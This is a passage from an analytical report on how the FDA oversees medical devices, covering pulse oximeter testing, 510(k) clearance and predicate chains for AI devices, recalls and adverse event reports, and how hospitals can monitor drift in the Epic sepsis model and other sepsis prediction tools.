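| Pairs of measurements | 200 or more | 3,000 or more |
| Volunteers with dark skin | 2 people or 15%, whichever is larger | At least 25% in the darkest of three groups |
| Measuring skin colour | No method given | A 10-shade chart (the Monk Skin Tone scale) and a colour-measuring instrument |
| Largest allowed difference in bias between groups | None given | Under 1.5 points at saturations above 85%, under 3.5 points from 70% to 85% |

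Under the draft, makers should also include every volunteer and every failed reading in the analysis. MedTech Dive reported that the FDA would also ask makers of oximeters already on sale to test them across skin tones. According to Fox's *FDA updates guidance on pulse ox devices used in healthcare*, the agency promised to review relabelled devices within 30 days.

Martin and colleagues think the new limit may be too loose. A gap of 1.5 points is at the upper end of what they measured, and gaps that size came with large differences in missed cases. But makers would have to show with statistical confidence that the gap is below the limit, so in practice most devices would need to do somewhat better than 1.5. Testing would also still use healthy volunteers, and an EquiOx investigator told the American College of Cardiology (2025) that oximeter readings are much less certain in critically ill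 patients than in volunteers in validation studies. The draft suggests a bench test with a simulator for poor circulation, which is unlikely to reproduce the combination of weak pulse and dark skin that led to so many missed cases in volunteers.

As of December 2026, the new guidance is still a draft. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed it as "Under Construction" and left it off both of the agency's priority lists. In October, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that finalizing it had become a second-tier priority for fiscal 2027, meaning the FDA will publish it if resources permit. FDA's *Pulse Oximeters* page says the new guidance will replace the 2013 guidance only once it is final, so a maker applying today can still follow the FDA's advice by testing 10 people, two of them with dark skin.

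## The record of AI-enabled devices on the US market

Like pulse oximeters, almost all AI-enabled medical devices sold in the United States reached the market through 510(k) clearance. The FDA's list of them, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, had 1,614 entries in September 2026. The technology vendor IntuitionLabs sorted these by submission number in its guide *FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Authorization Pathways* (2026) and counted 1,553 clearances through 510(k) (96.2%), 40 De Novo grants and 21 premarket approvals. IDx-DR is on the list, but its prospective trial was unusual.

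The number of authorized AI-enabled devices has grown quickly in recent years. The FDA authorized only 33 between 1995, when its list begins, and 2015. The list had 343 devices when the agency first released it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA releases database of 343 authorized AI-powered medical devices*. Kim (2026), in the law review article *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, counts 18 authorizations in 2016 and 235 in 2024. The total number of medical devices the FDA authorized each year barely changed over the same period.

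Of the 1,357 devices listed by December 2025, 1,059 (78%) were for radiology, 126 for the heart and blood vessels and 62 for neurology (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*). Most of the software therefore works on images that a specialist can also examine, whereas a caller who is given a depression score has no such check.

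The FDA compiles the list by looking for AI-related terms in public documents, so it misses some devices. The list also records authorizations rather than devices, so statistics drawn from it can count the same device more than once. According to IntuitionLabs, the 1,016 authorizations in one academic count to 2024 covered only 736 different devices, presumably because makers had new versions authorized.

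### Chains of predicates

A predicate may have a predicate of its own, and small losses can accumulate along the chain even if every comparison is sound, a problem critics call predicate creep. Suppose reviewers accept a new device as equivalent when its sensitivity is up to 2 percentage points below its predicate's. If the original device detected 90% of cases, the fifth generation after it could detect 80%.

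The technology can also change along a chain of predicates. Kim traced the chain for WRDensity, AI software cleared in 2020 that assesses breast density on mammograms. It runs through earlier AI products to devices that used no AI, and stops in 1991 only because the FDA kept no earlier predicate records for it. About a third of AI devices cleared through 510(k) originate from non-AI devices, according to research cited by Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*.

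The best-documented failure of such a chain involves the ASR XL, an artificial hip in which a metal ball turns inside a metal cup. DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, made the device, and the FDA cleared it in July 2008. Metal-on-metal hips were in class III, the highest-risk class. But a compromise dating from the 1976 device law let makers of some older types of class III device keep using 510(k), so DePuy did not have to run a clinical trial.

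In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, a 2013 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the predicates of DePuy's ASR XL and found 95 devices. The earliest were three metal hips sold before 1976. Manufacturers had dropped all three long before 2008 because patients needed repeat surgery far more often than with other hips, according to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013). DePuy had also matched the ASR XL's surface, metal-on-metal joint and large ball to different predicates, but no earlier hip had combined all three features.

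The FDA had never assessed many of these ancestors for safety and effectiveness. Clearance therefore meant only that the FDA considered the new hip, in the words of Ardaugh and colleagues, "no less safe and no less effective than a predicate". *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reports that the rules still allow a recalled device to be a predicate if its maker withdrew it voluntarily and was not forced to by the FDA or a court.

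Australia's national joint registry exposed the problem. It records which implant each patient received and whether surgeons later replaced it, so researchers can compare failure rates between models. According to Ardaugh and colleagues, the ASR's high rate of repeat surgery was evident after nine months in such a comparison. *Framing the failure of medical implants* (Maniatopoulos, Hopkins and colleagues, 2019) includes a timeline in which the registry reported high rates for the ASR line in 2007, a year before the US clearance, and again in 2008. The registry for England and Wales followed in 2009. DePuy withdrew the ASR in Australia late that year and worldwide in August 2010.

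*Long-Term Outcomes of Articular Surface Replacement (ASR) Implant in Hip Arthroplasty* gives Australian figures for a related version, the ASR resurfacing implant, which caps the thigh bone. At five years, surgeons had replaced 10.9% of these implants, compared with 4% of other resurfacing implants. Maniatopoulos and colleagues put the ASR's ten-year replacement rate at 44%, when British guidance called for less than 5%.

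One bad hip implant does not show how often 510(k) clearance goes wrong, and nearly all AI devices are in class II, where a failure should do less damage. The registry worked because a failed hip leads to a second operation, which is easy to count. Most AI software has no equivalent event to count when it fails, for example by missing a tumour, so a registry for AI would have to store each output and match it with the patient's eventual diagnosis.

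### Does equivalence make sense for AI?

Kim argues that the 510(k) comparison is even less suitable for AI than for implants. The behavior of a clamp or a catheter follows largely from its design, so two similar designs will probably behave alike. It is much harder to tell from a neural network's design what the network has learned. In one experiment that Kim cites, researchers trained four identical networks from different random starting points, and some of the features one network learned had no counterpart in the others. In another, researchers repeatedly retrained a language model called BERT, changing only the random starting values of its final layer, and its accuracy varied by tens of percentage points. Two AI products could therefore have the same technological characteristics on paper and perform very differently.

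Kim also finds it unclear how the FDA decides whether a device with different characteristics raises different questions of safety and effectiveness. Under the statute, the agency may request only the information it needs for the decision, by the least burdensome means. The risk classes depend mainly on a device's purpose, so they do not single out AI for closer scrutiny. Software that analyses snoring and software that assesses a stroke in its first six hours are both in class II. The five largest categories of AI device, which hold nearly half of the total, have no special controls written with AI in mind.

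Kim also cites a 2022 review of 86 AI systems for radiology, 70 of which performed worse on data from outside their development datasets. Performance fell by 5% or less in about half of the systems, but by more than 20% in a few. So a maker that tests only on its own data will usually overestimate how well its product works elsewhere.

The argument is a convincing objection to comparing designs, but a 510(k) applicant can also compare results. If a maker tests its software on suitable patients against a good reference standard, it hardly matters whether its network resembles the predicate's. The 510(k) pathway does require some testing, as Abulibdeh and colleagues, who are also critics, acknowledge, so Kim overstates the problem in describing it as having no testing requirements. iHealthScreen, whose eye-disease software had to meet the special controls first set for IDx-DR, ran a prospective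 trial. In categories without such controls, more depends on what an individual reviewer asks for.

About 15 of the 40 AI scientists in an FDA unit that advised device reviewers left or lost their jobs in early 2025, according to a Reuters investigation republished by Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). Two former employees said the workload of some reviewers had nearly doubled. The health department told Reuters that the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI as to other products and is still recruiting.

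Defenders of 510(k) can argue that it is fast and that much of the work it covers is incremental. If 1,016 authorizations cover 736 devices, more than a quarter of the authorizations went to products that already had one. Requiring a clinical trial for each new version would discourage makers from improving their software and leave some patients using the worse version in the meantime. The Congressional Research Service reports that some stakeholders consider the FDA's existing powers adequate and flexible. The agency can exempt a class II device type from premarket notification, an option that had been under consideration for several kinds of AI radiology software. According to IntuitionLabs, trade groups responding to draft FDA guidance on AI warned that "a rigid, one-size-fits-all approach" would overburden makers of lower-risk products.

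This is a good defence of quick clearance for version 3 of a product whose maker tested version 1 on patients. It is a much weaker defence for a product whose chain of predicates contains no such test, and readers often cannot tell the two apart from the public record.

### What the public summaries leave out

When the FDA clears a device, it usually publishes a summary of the evidence. Three teams have examined these documents in bulk.

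| | Lin and colleagues | Windecker and colleagues | Abulibdeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices | 691, to July 2023 | 903, to August 2024 | 1,357, to December 2025 |
| Where they looked | FDA summaries | FDA website and summaries | FDA records, a trial registry and a database of medical papers |
| Main gap | 323 summaries give no study design | 218 state that there was no clinical study, and 180 do not say | 1,323 devices had no linked registered trial |
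| Randomized trials | 6 | 12 | Not counted |
| Studies of patient outcomes | 3 | Not counted | 3 |

Lin and colleagues found that 368 of the 691 summaries (53%) gave no sample size and 660 (96%) did not describe the participants' demographics. Reported sample sizes ranged from 5 to 374,160 people, with a median of 300. Only 24% of summaries reported sensitivity, 22% specificity and 6% positive predictive value. Some devices sharpen images or plan treatment and have no sensitivity to report, but they can hardly account for the three-quarters of summaries that omit it. Sixty summaries compared performance between groups of patients, usually by sex or age. Seventeen did so by race or ethnicity, and one by skin tone.

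Windecker and colleagues found a clinical performance study in 505 of 903 files. More than half of those 505 files did not state the study's design. Of the remaining studies, 12 were randomized, 41 were prospective without randomization, and 193 were retrospective, meaning that investigators ran the software on existing records. A retrospective test can measure accuracy well if the records are representative, but it cannot reveal practical failures like the missing results at the German hospital that tested IDx-DR.

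Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for trials that measured whether patients fared better. They followed links from FDA summaries to a trial registry and ran automated searches for publications. Only 34 devices were linked to a registered trial, and 28 of those trials had accuracy or another indirect measure as their main result. Three measured a patient outcome, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function. The search may have missed trials that the summaries did not link to, and the definition of a patient outcome was strict. Even if the search missed nine out of ten trials that measured patient outcomes, only about 2% of devices would have had one.

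As with the oximeters, evidence missing from a public summary may still have been in the application, and Abulibdeh and colleagues say that a lack of published evidence need not mean the agency reviewed the product badly. The 218 files explicitly recording that no clinical study took place are harder to excuse, though bench testing may be enough for some products, such as a tool that removes noise from a scan.

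Reporting has improved in some ways. Of the summaries from 2021 onward, 19% compared performance between groups, up from 2.5% of earlier ones. But 13% reported the results of a safety assessment, down from 37%.

### Recalls in the first year

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled. They counted each pairing of a device with a recall number as one event, for a total of 182. Of these events, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, and diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109.

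That 43.4% is about double the corresponding share for all 510(k) devices, according to Lee and colleagues. The comparison concerns when recalls happened, not how many devices had one, though Reuters reported it as about twice the recall rate. It is also somewhat biased against AI devices, because many are so new that any recall could only have been an early one. If the FDA cleared a product ten months before the study, for example, any recall it had must have fallen within the first year.

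Another figure in the same paper does allow for differences in follow-up. An estimated 3.4% of AI devices have a recall in their first year, a further 3.1% over the next two years and 1.7% over the two after that. The risk is therefore highest soon after clearance, as one would expect if premarket review missed faults that ordinary use quickly reveals.

Lee and colleagues also found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Their model adjusted for the type of company, the year and the medical specialty, but not for whether the product included hardware. That omission probably matters, because *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that recalls were more common among products with hardware. Of the 903 devices studied, 43 had a recall. The rate was 12.1% for products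 that combined software with hardware and 2.1% for software alone.

In Ren and colleagues' raw figures, 7.8% of devices without a clinical study were recalled, compared with 2.6% of those with one. The difference was much smaller once their model accounted for hardware and other characteristics. For a typical radiology product with no reported safety problems, the model estimated a first-year recall risk of 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost completely. These data do not establish that clinical testing prevents recalls, though it may well do so.

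Many of the recalls had nothing to do with AI. The reasons Lin and colleagues list for recalls of 40 devices include a probe handle that could crack, weak batteries and lubricating grease that left spots on images of the head. Other recalls involved ordinary software faults, such as a program that could bring up the wrong patient when a doctor compared scans. One recall was for low sensitivity that delayed diagnosis and treatment, the kind of failure that premarket accuracy testing should catch.

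### Reports of harm, and what caused it

The FDA's database of adverse event reports contains even less information about AI. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 AI devices cleared through 510(k) to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two kinds of product, a bioMérieux machine that identifies microbes and a DarioHealth blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports. This does not mean that those products were the least safe, since they may have had more users or makers who were more conscientious about reporting.

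The database classed two of the 943 events as deaths, both of people using the glucose monitor, but according to the text of the reports neither death was related to the device. Other entries were too incomplete to interpret. None of the 943 included the location of the event, 73% did not record whether a health professional had made the report, and 32% had no date. Reporters can classify an event as a malfunction, injury or death, but software that has become less accurate because a hospital's patients have changed does not clearly fit any of these categories.

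Reuters found at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the FDA's AI list. At least 115 of them, or 8%, mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Some of the others may involve AI errors that nobody recognized, but most give no reason to think that AI was involved.

The most serious cases Reuters describes involve the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury during the system's first three years or so on the market. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the system. By November 2025 the FDA had received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, with at least 10 people injured. Most of the injury reports allege that the system misled surgeons about the position of their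 instruments. Two patients who had strokes after damage to a major artery are suing and allege that the AI contributed.

Acclarent denies the allegations. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns it, says the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the AI to any injury. The courts had not ruled when Reuters published its investigation in February 2026.

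The rise from 8 reports to at least 100 deserves investigation, but it cannot show that AI made the surgery more dangerous. Nobody has published how many operations used TruDi before and after the AI was added, so the increase could partly reflect wider use. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports of one incident, and lawsuits and news coverage can prompt more reports. Acclarent has said that the AI identifies anatomy and calculates the shortest path between two points the surgeon selects, but this doesn't establish whether it also helps track the instruments. Investigators would need the system's logs from each operation and a count of operations with and without the AI feature to determine whether the AI increased the risk.

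A smaller group of reports is more relevant to AI that infers a patient's condition. According to at least 16 of them, Medtronic's implanted heart monitors, which use AI to filter out false alerts, failed to recognize abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and told Reuters that the device had missed only one abnormal rhythm, and that some of the incidents came from problems in displaying the data. The company has an interest in that conclusion, and it declined to explain each case fully. But it could at least compare the stored heart signal with the device's output, which would be impossible for a product that keeps only a score.

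### Plans for changing a device after clearance

Makers of AI devices often want to retrain them on new data, and each significant change can require a new submission to the FDA. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the agency review such changes in advance, as part of the original application. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA proposed these plans in 2019, Congress gave them a legal basis in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on plans for AI in August 2025.

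*Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* sets out the three parts of a plan. A description lists the modifications the maker intends to make. A protocol explains how the maker will develop and test each one, and what results the new version must achieve before release. An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks. The maker can release a modification without going back to the FDA as long as it stays within the plan and the device remains safe and effective, though the maker may have to update the label or notify users.

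Fibresolve, a system that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, received FDA authorization with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which its maker later used to release a retrained version. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. The maker had to test it on patients whose data had not been used in the retraining, and show that it was not meaningfully worse than the old version in subgroups. These conditions are sensible, and stricter in one respect than the usual 510(k) comparison, because every update must meet the original device's targets, so performance cannot drift downward over a series of updates as it can over a chain of predicates.

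Few makers seem to have taken up the option. Research on devices authorized between 2023 and 2025 found "low overall adoption", according to IntuitionLabs, and concluded that unidentified barriers remained. One likely barrier is that a maker has to know when it applies what it will want to change. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, which discusses a plan to add PCCPs to EU device law, notes that makers of innovative AI often cannot predict this. If a hospital buys a new type of scanner and the software starts making mistakes on its images, a PCCP helps only if the maker had foreseen that kind of update. Otherwise the maker may need a new 510(k) for the fix, and the old version can stay in use until the fix is ready.

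## Hospital sepsis alerts and monitoring for drift

A plan for updating software helps only if somebody notices when the software starts making mistakes. Epic Systems, whose software 56% of US hospitals and health systems use, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018 without FDA authorization, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Hospitals had been using it for about three years before a large independent test showed how poorly it worked.

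About one in three patients who die in hospital has sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, have many other causes. That tool calculates a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes from the patient's electronic record. Its first version multiplies each item of information by a fixed weight and adds the results. Staff get an alert when the score reaches a cut-off the hospital chose.

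### The Michigan test

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined the model's scores for 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Sepsis developed in 2,552 (7%) of their 38,455 hospitalizations between December 2018 and October 2019.

The main result was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

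With the cut-off at 6, the model raised an alert in 6,971 hospitalizations, or 18%. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, so its sensitivity was 33%. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Doctors had recognised many of the cases themselves, and the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, one for every 38 hospitalizations with an alert.

Much of the gap between the two AUCs comes from how Epic and the Michigan team defined a sepsis case. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the Michigan study, explained that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. Epic had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, and doctors miss some cases. The Michigan team used a definition closer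 to the one federal agencies use and ignored scores calculated after a clinician had already acted. Singh thought Epic's analysis addressed a question of little use to hospitals or patients, though he did not think the analysis was wrong.

Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company objected that the researchers had chosen a low cut-off suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. It also argued that hospitals need to tune the model before using it, and that the model would probably have caught the 183 patients in live use.

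The objection to the cut-off is weak. A higher cut-off would have reduced false alarms, but it would have missed even more cases than the two-thirds already missed, and the AUC does not depend on the cut-off. The 183 patients are a better argument, since a nurse might think it worth checking 38 patients to find one whose treatment was late. However, staff might stop paying attention after that many alerts.

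Tests elsewhere gave similar results on average. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies and found an AUC of 0.65. But performance varied widely between hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

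### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in November 2022. It combines many decision trees instead of using one formula, and Epic designed it so that each hospital can retrain it on its own records, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. It is also trained using the Sepsis-3 clinical definition, which requires a suspected infection and signs of organ failure.

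In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) compared the old and new versions of the model on the same patients at four health systems, using 227,091 hospital encounters between 2023 and 2025. The new version did better at all four, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. To compare the health systems fairly, the researchers set the cut-off at each so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

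| Version 2 | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before patients met the definition | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

A hospital that copied another's cut-off could miss many sepsis cases. At Michigan, Emory's cut-off of 37 would have caught far fewer than 60% of them. All four hospital systems had also retrained the model on their own patients first, so the results don't show how it performs without retraining.

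The figures exclude patients who met the definition of sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against relying on scores that early. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Many were probably already septic when they arrived, so an alert could have given little warning. If they counted as missed, the model would have caught about 42% of Michigan's cases instead of 60%.

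False alarms remain a problem. Staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 scores above the cut-off to find one patient who would develop sepsis in the next 12 hours. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for several hours, which reduces interruptions but does not make any alert more likely to be right.

By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, according to figures from Epic that Wong, Currey and colleagues cite. More than 100 organizations were still using the old one, four years after the Michigan study.

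### The exemption for decision support

Congress exempted some clinical decision support software in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the FDA's current interpretation, lists the four conditions that software must meet to fall outside the definition of a medical device. It must not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test equipment, or signals and patterns from equipment such as a heart monitor. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline. It must support or give recommendations to a health professional, so software that advises patients does not qualify. The professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently and not rely primarily on the software.

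A sepsis alert does not easily meet the last condition. In principle, a doctor could read the chart and decide whether the score makes sense, but the alert is meant to make someone act quickly. The new version's many decision trees are also much harder to check than a list of weights.

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted the exemption narrowly. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* reported that the agency treated a risk score for a specific disease as a specific diagnostic output, so such a score fails the third condition. TechTarget's *FDA Releases Guidance on AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Tools* reported that the guidance listed sepsis prediction among the functions the FDA should regulate. By then, hospitals had been using Epic's model for four years.

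The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. It dropped the general statement about risk scores and said it does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The FDA's example is a score that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. A score that estimates the same risk over the next 24 hours would still be a regulated device, because a doctor would not have time to examine its basis.

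At a public briefing in March, transcribed in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), officials confirmed that software that analyses patient information to detect sepsis and alert staff is still a device after the change. They gave a similar answer about software that analyses voice recordings to make recommendations about mental illness, which would probably fail the first two conditions.

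The FDA's concern about urgent decisions is based on automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, objects that doctors make urgent decisions all the time and that the agency's only evidence is a 2004 article from an aeronautics institute. Cooley is right that this is thin support for a rule covering so much software. But even if pressure didn't make doctors more trusting, it would still leave them less time to check the software's reasoning, which is what the fourth condition requires.

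The new policy could also encourage developers to redesign products to avoid review. Officials said at the briefing that neither an alert nor an acute care setting automatically makes software a device. A developer might therefore remove the alarm from a sepsis tool and show the same score, with no improvement in accuracy, as background information. The FDA could still object if doctors had to act on the score urgently. Because guidance is not legally binding, a developer that thinks its product is exempt can act on its own reading of the statute until the FDA challenges it.

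### Two sepsis tools that went through review

In April 2024, the FDA authorized an AI tool for sepsis for the first time, MedTech Dive reported. The tool, Sepsis ImmunoScore, is made by the Chicago company Prenosis and was authorized through the De Novo route. It uses up to 22 items from a patient's record to assign one of four risk levels for the next 24 hours. The FDA's order limits it to patients for whom a doctor already suspects sepsis and has ordered a blood culture. Epic's model, by contrast, scores almost everyone in the hospital, most of whom will never develop sepsis.

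The special controls in the order address most of the problems that the Michigan team found in Epic's model. The maker must test the software on data from representative patients that was not used to develop it, justify its definition of sepsis on clinical grounds, and report results by hospital and demographic group. The maker must also have a plan for monitoring performance in real use, which the special controls for IDx-DR do not require. Under the plan, the maker must detect changes, identify their causes and tell users how well the device is currently working.

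On 30 April 2026 the FDA cleared a second product, from Bayesian Health, with ImmunoScore as its predicate. Like Epic's model, it continuously monitors adults throughout their hospital stay. The company calls it the first FDA-cleared AI device to detect sepsis before a clinician suspects it, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*. The FDA therefore accepted a tool for patients already suspected of having sepsis as the predicate for one that screens every monitored patient, which is much harder.

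The maker did test the product on the new task. Innolitics' *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device* (2026) describes a study of 7,732 encounters at four hospitals, in which physicians helped decide who had sepsis. The software flagged 79.4% of encounters with sepsis and left 89.5% of the others unflagged. Innolitics lists a target of more than 80% for the lower end of both confidence intervals, which the first result missed with a lower end of 74.2%.

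Only 11.7% of the device's flags were correct, about the same as for Epic's old version at Michigan. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because one is based on flags and the other on hospitalizations, and sepsis was less than half as common in the Bayesian Health study. Still, FDA review evidently does not guarantee few false alarms, though it did produce a published estimate, available before hospitals bought the product, of how many to expect.

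### The alert surge of early 2020

Sepsis alerts increased sharply when Covid-19 reached American hospitals. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from Epic's model in four health systems. In the three weeks after the first Covid case, the share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363, even though the number of patients fell by 35% because hospitals had cancelled routine surgery. At the old rate, this smaller number of patients would have triggered about 620 alerts a day. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained about the number of alerts, and the hospital switched them off in April 2020.

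This could have been drift, but the alert counts are not enough to tell. The researchers did not measure accuracy, and the patients who remained in hospital were sicker on average, so more of them may have needed attention. Four kinds of change can affect a model's performance, and several can happen at once.

| What changes | Example for a sepsis alert | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs | A laboratory buys a new analyser that gives slightly higher readings | Scores rise although patients are no sicker |
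| The prevalence of the disease | A hospital cancels routine surgery and keeps its sickest patients | The share of alerts that are right rises |
| The link between inputs and disease | A new virus causes the same abnormal readings as bacterial sepsis | The same score means a different risk |
| The software | The vendor retrains the model, or the hospital changes the cut-off | Sensitivity and false alarms both change |

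A change in prevalence can look like a change in the model. If the proportion of Michigan's patients with sepsis had risen from 7% to 14% and nothing else had changed, the share of the old version's alerts that were correct would have gone from 12% to 24%.

A change in the link between inputs and disease is the hardest to notice, because every input can look normal while the score's meaning changes. Software changes should be the easiest to notice because they are deliberate. A predetermined change control plan covers updates that the device's maker intends, but a maker that builds on another company's general-purpose model may not control when that model changes.

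### What monitoring can detect

Hospitals can monitor the inputs, the outputs or the confirmed outcomes. Checking inputs means comparing recent data with the data used to test the model. A computer can do this daily and would quickly detect a new analyser or a blood test whose results had stopped reaching the record. Checking outputs means tracking the scores and the number of alerts, which would have revealed the 2020 surge within two or three weeks. Both checks are fast and inexpensive because they don't require a diagnosis, but they can't show whether the software is still accurate.

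Only confirmed outcomes can do that, and they accumulate slowly. Suppose a model had a sensitivity of 80% when a hospital bought it, and the hospital wants to know whether it has fallen to 70%. It uses a statistical test with a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed (a two-sided test) and an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it has happened. With p₀ for the old sensitivity and p₁ for the new one, the number of confirmed sepsis cases needed is:

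n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

Here that gives (0.784 + 0.386)² / 0.01, or about 137 cases. A hospital with 20 cases a month would need seven months to see that many. By then a model with 70% sensitivity would have missed about 41 patients, 14 more than at 80%.

| Sensitivity falls from 80% to | Confirmed cases needed | Time at 20 cases a month |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 528 | 26 months |
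| 70% | 137 | 7 months |
| 60% | 36 | 2 months |

Large hospitals can detect such a fall much faster. Michigan had about eight cases of sepsis a day in the 2021 study, so it would have reached 137 in under three weeks. A small hospital might never detect a problem that affects one group of patients. If 10% of its 20 monthly cases were in that group, it would need almost six years to detect the same fall among them.

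These numbers are also somewhat optimistic. The formula assumes the hospital knows the original sensitivity exactly, and if staff run the test every month, the risk of a false alarm builds up. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* suggests comparing each new prediction with the patient's outcome as results come in, a method called prequential testing. This method has a long history in economic forecasting, but according to the paper, it needs more research before anyone relies on it in medicine.

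Confirming cases also takes a lot of work. To measure sensitivity, a hospital must look for sepsis among patients the model did not flag, and at Michigan only about one in 18 unflagged hospitalizations involved sepsis. If reviewers picked charts at random, they would have to read about 2,060 to find 137 cases, which would take more than 500 hours at 15 minutes per chart.

Hospitals can avoid most of that work by having a computer identify sepsis from the records. Wong, Currey and colleagues did this, counting a case when a patient had signs of organ failure, a culture of blood or another body fluid, and at least two doses of antibiotics. But if both the model and the doctors miss a patient's sepsis, nobody orders the culture or the antibiotics, so the computer never counts the case.

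### When successful treatment looks like failure

A sepsis alert is meant to change what happens to the patient, which makes it hard to judge afterwards. Suppose 100 patients will develop sepsis if nobody intervenes. The model flags 80 of them, along with 320 patients who would not develop it. Doctors treat the flagged patients early and prevent sepsis in 40 of the 80.

| | If nobody acts on the alerts | If early treatment prevents 40 cases |
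|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases in the records | 100 | 60 |
| Cases the model flagged | 80 | 40 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Apparent false alarms | 320 | 360 |
| Share of alerts that seem right | 20% | 10% |

The model's predictions are the same in both columns, but its sensitivity appears to fall by more than in the worked example. A hospital using that test could conclude that its software was failing, when the apparent fall occurred because the software had saved 40 people from sepsis. If the hospital then retrained the model on these records, the new version would learn to rate patients like those 40 as low risk.

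The bias can also go in the opposite direction. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which are part of the definition of sepsis that researchers use. Some patients then count as cases partly because the model flagged them. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results, but they found recorded sepsis rates did not change significantly after hospitals switched to the new version.

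The cleanest solution is to run the model silently, so that it calculates scores but staff don't see them. This works well if the hospital hasn't started using the model yet. Afterwards it means withholding warnings that staff depend on, so the four health systems in the 2026 study could not do it. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) proposes using causal inference, a set of statistical methods for estimating what would have happened without the treatment. These estimates need good records of who received treatment and why, which busy wards may not keep.

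### Who would pay, and who has the data

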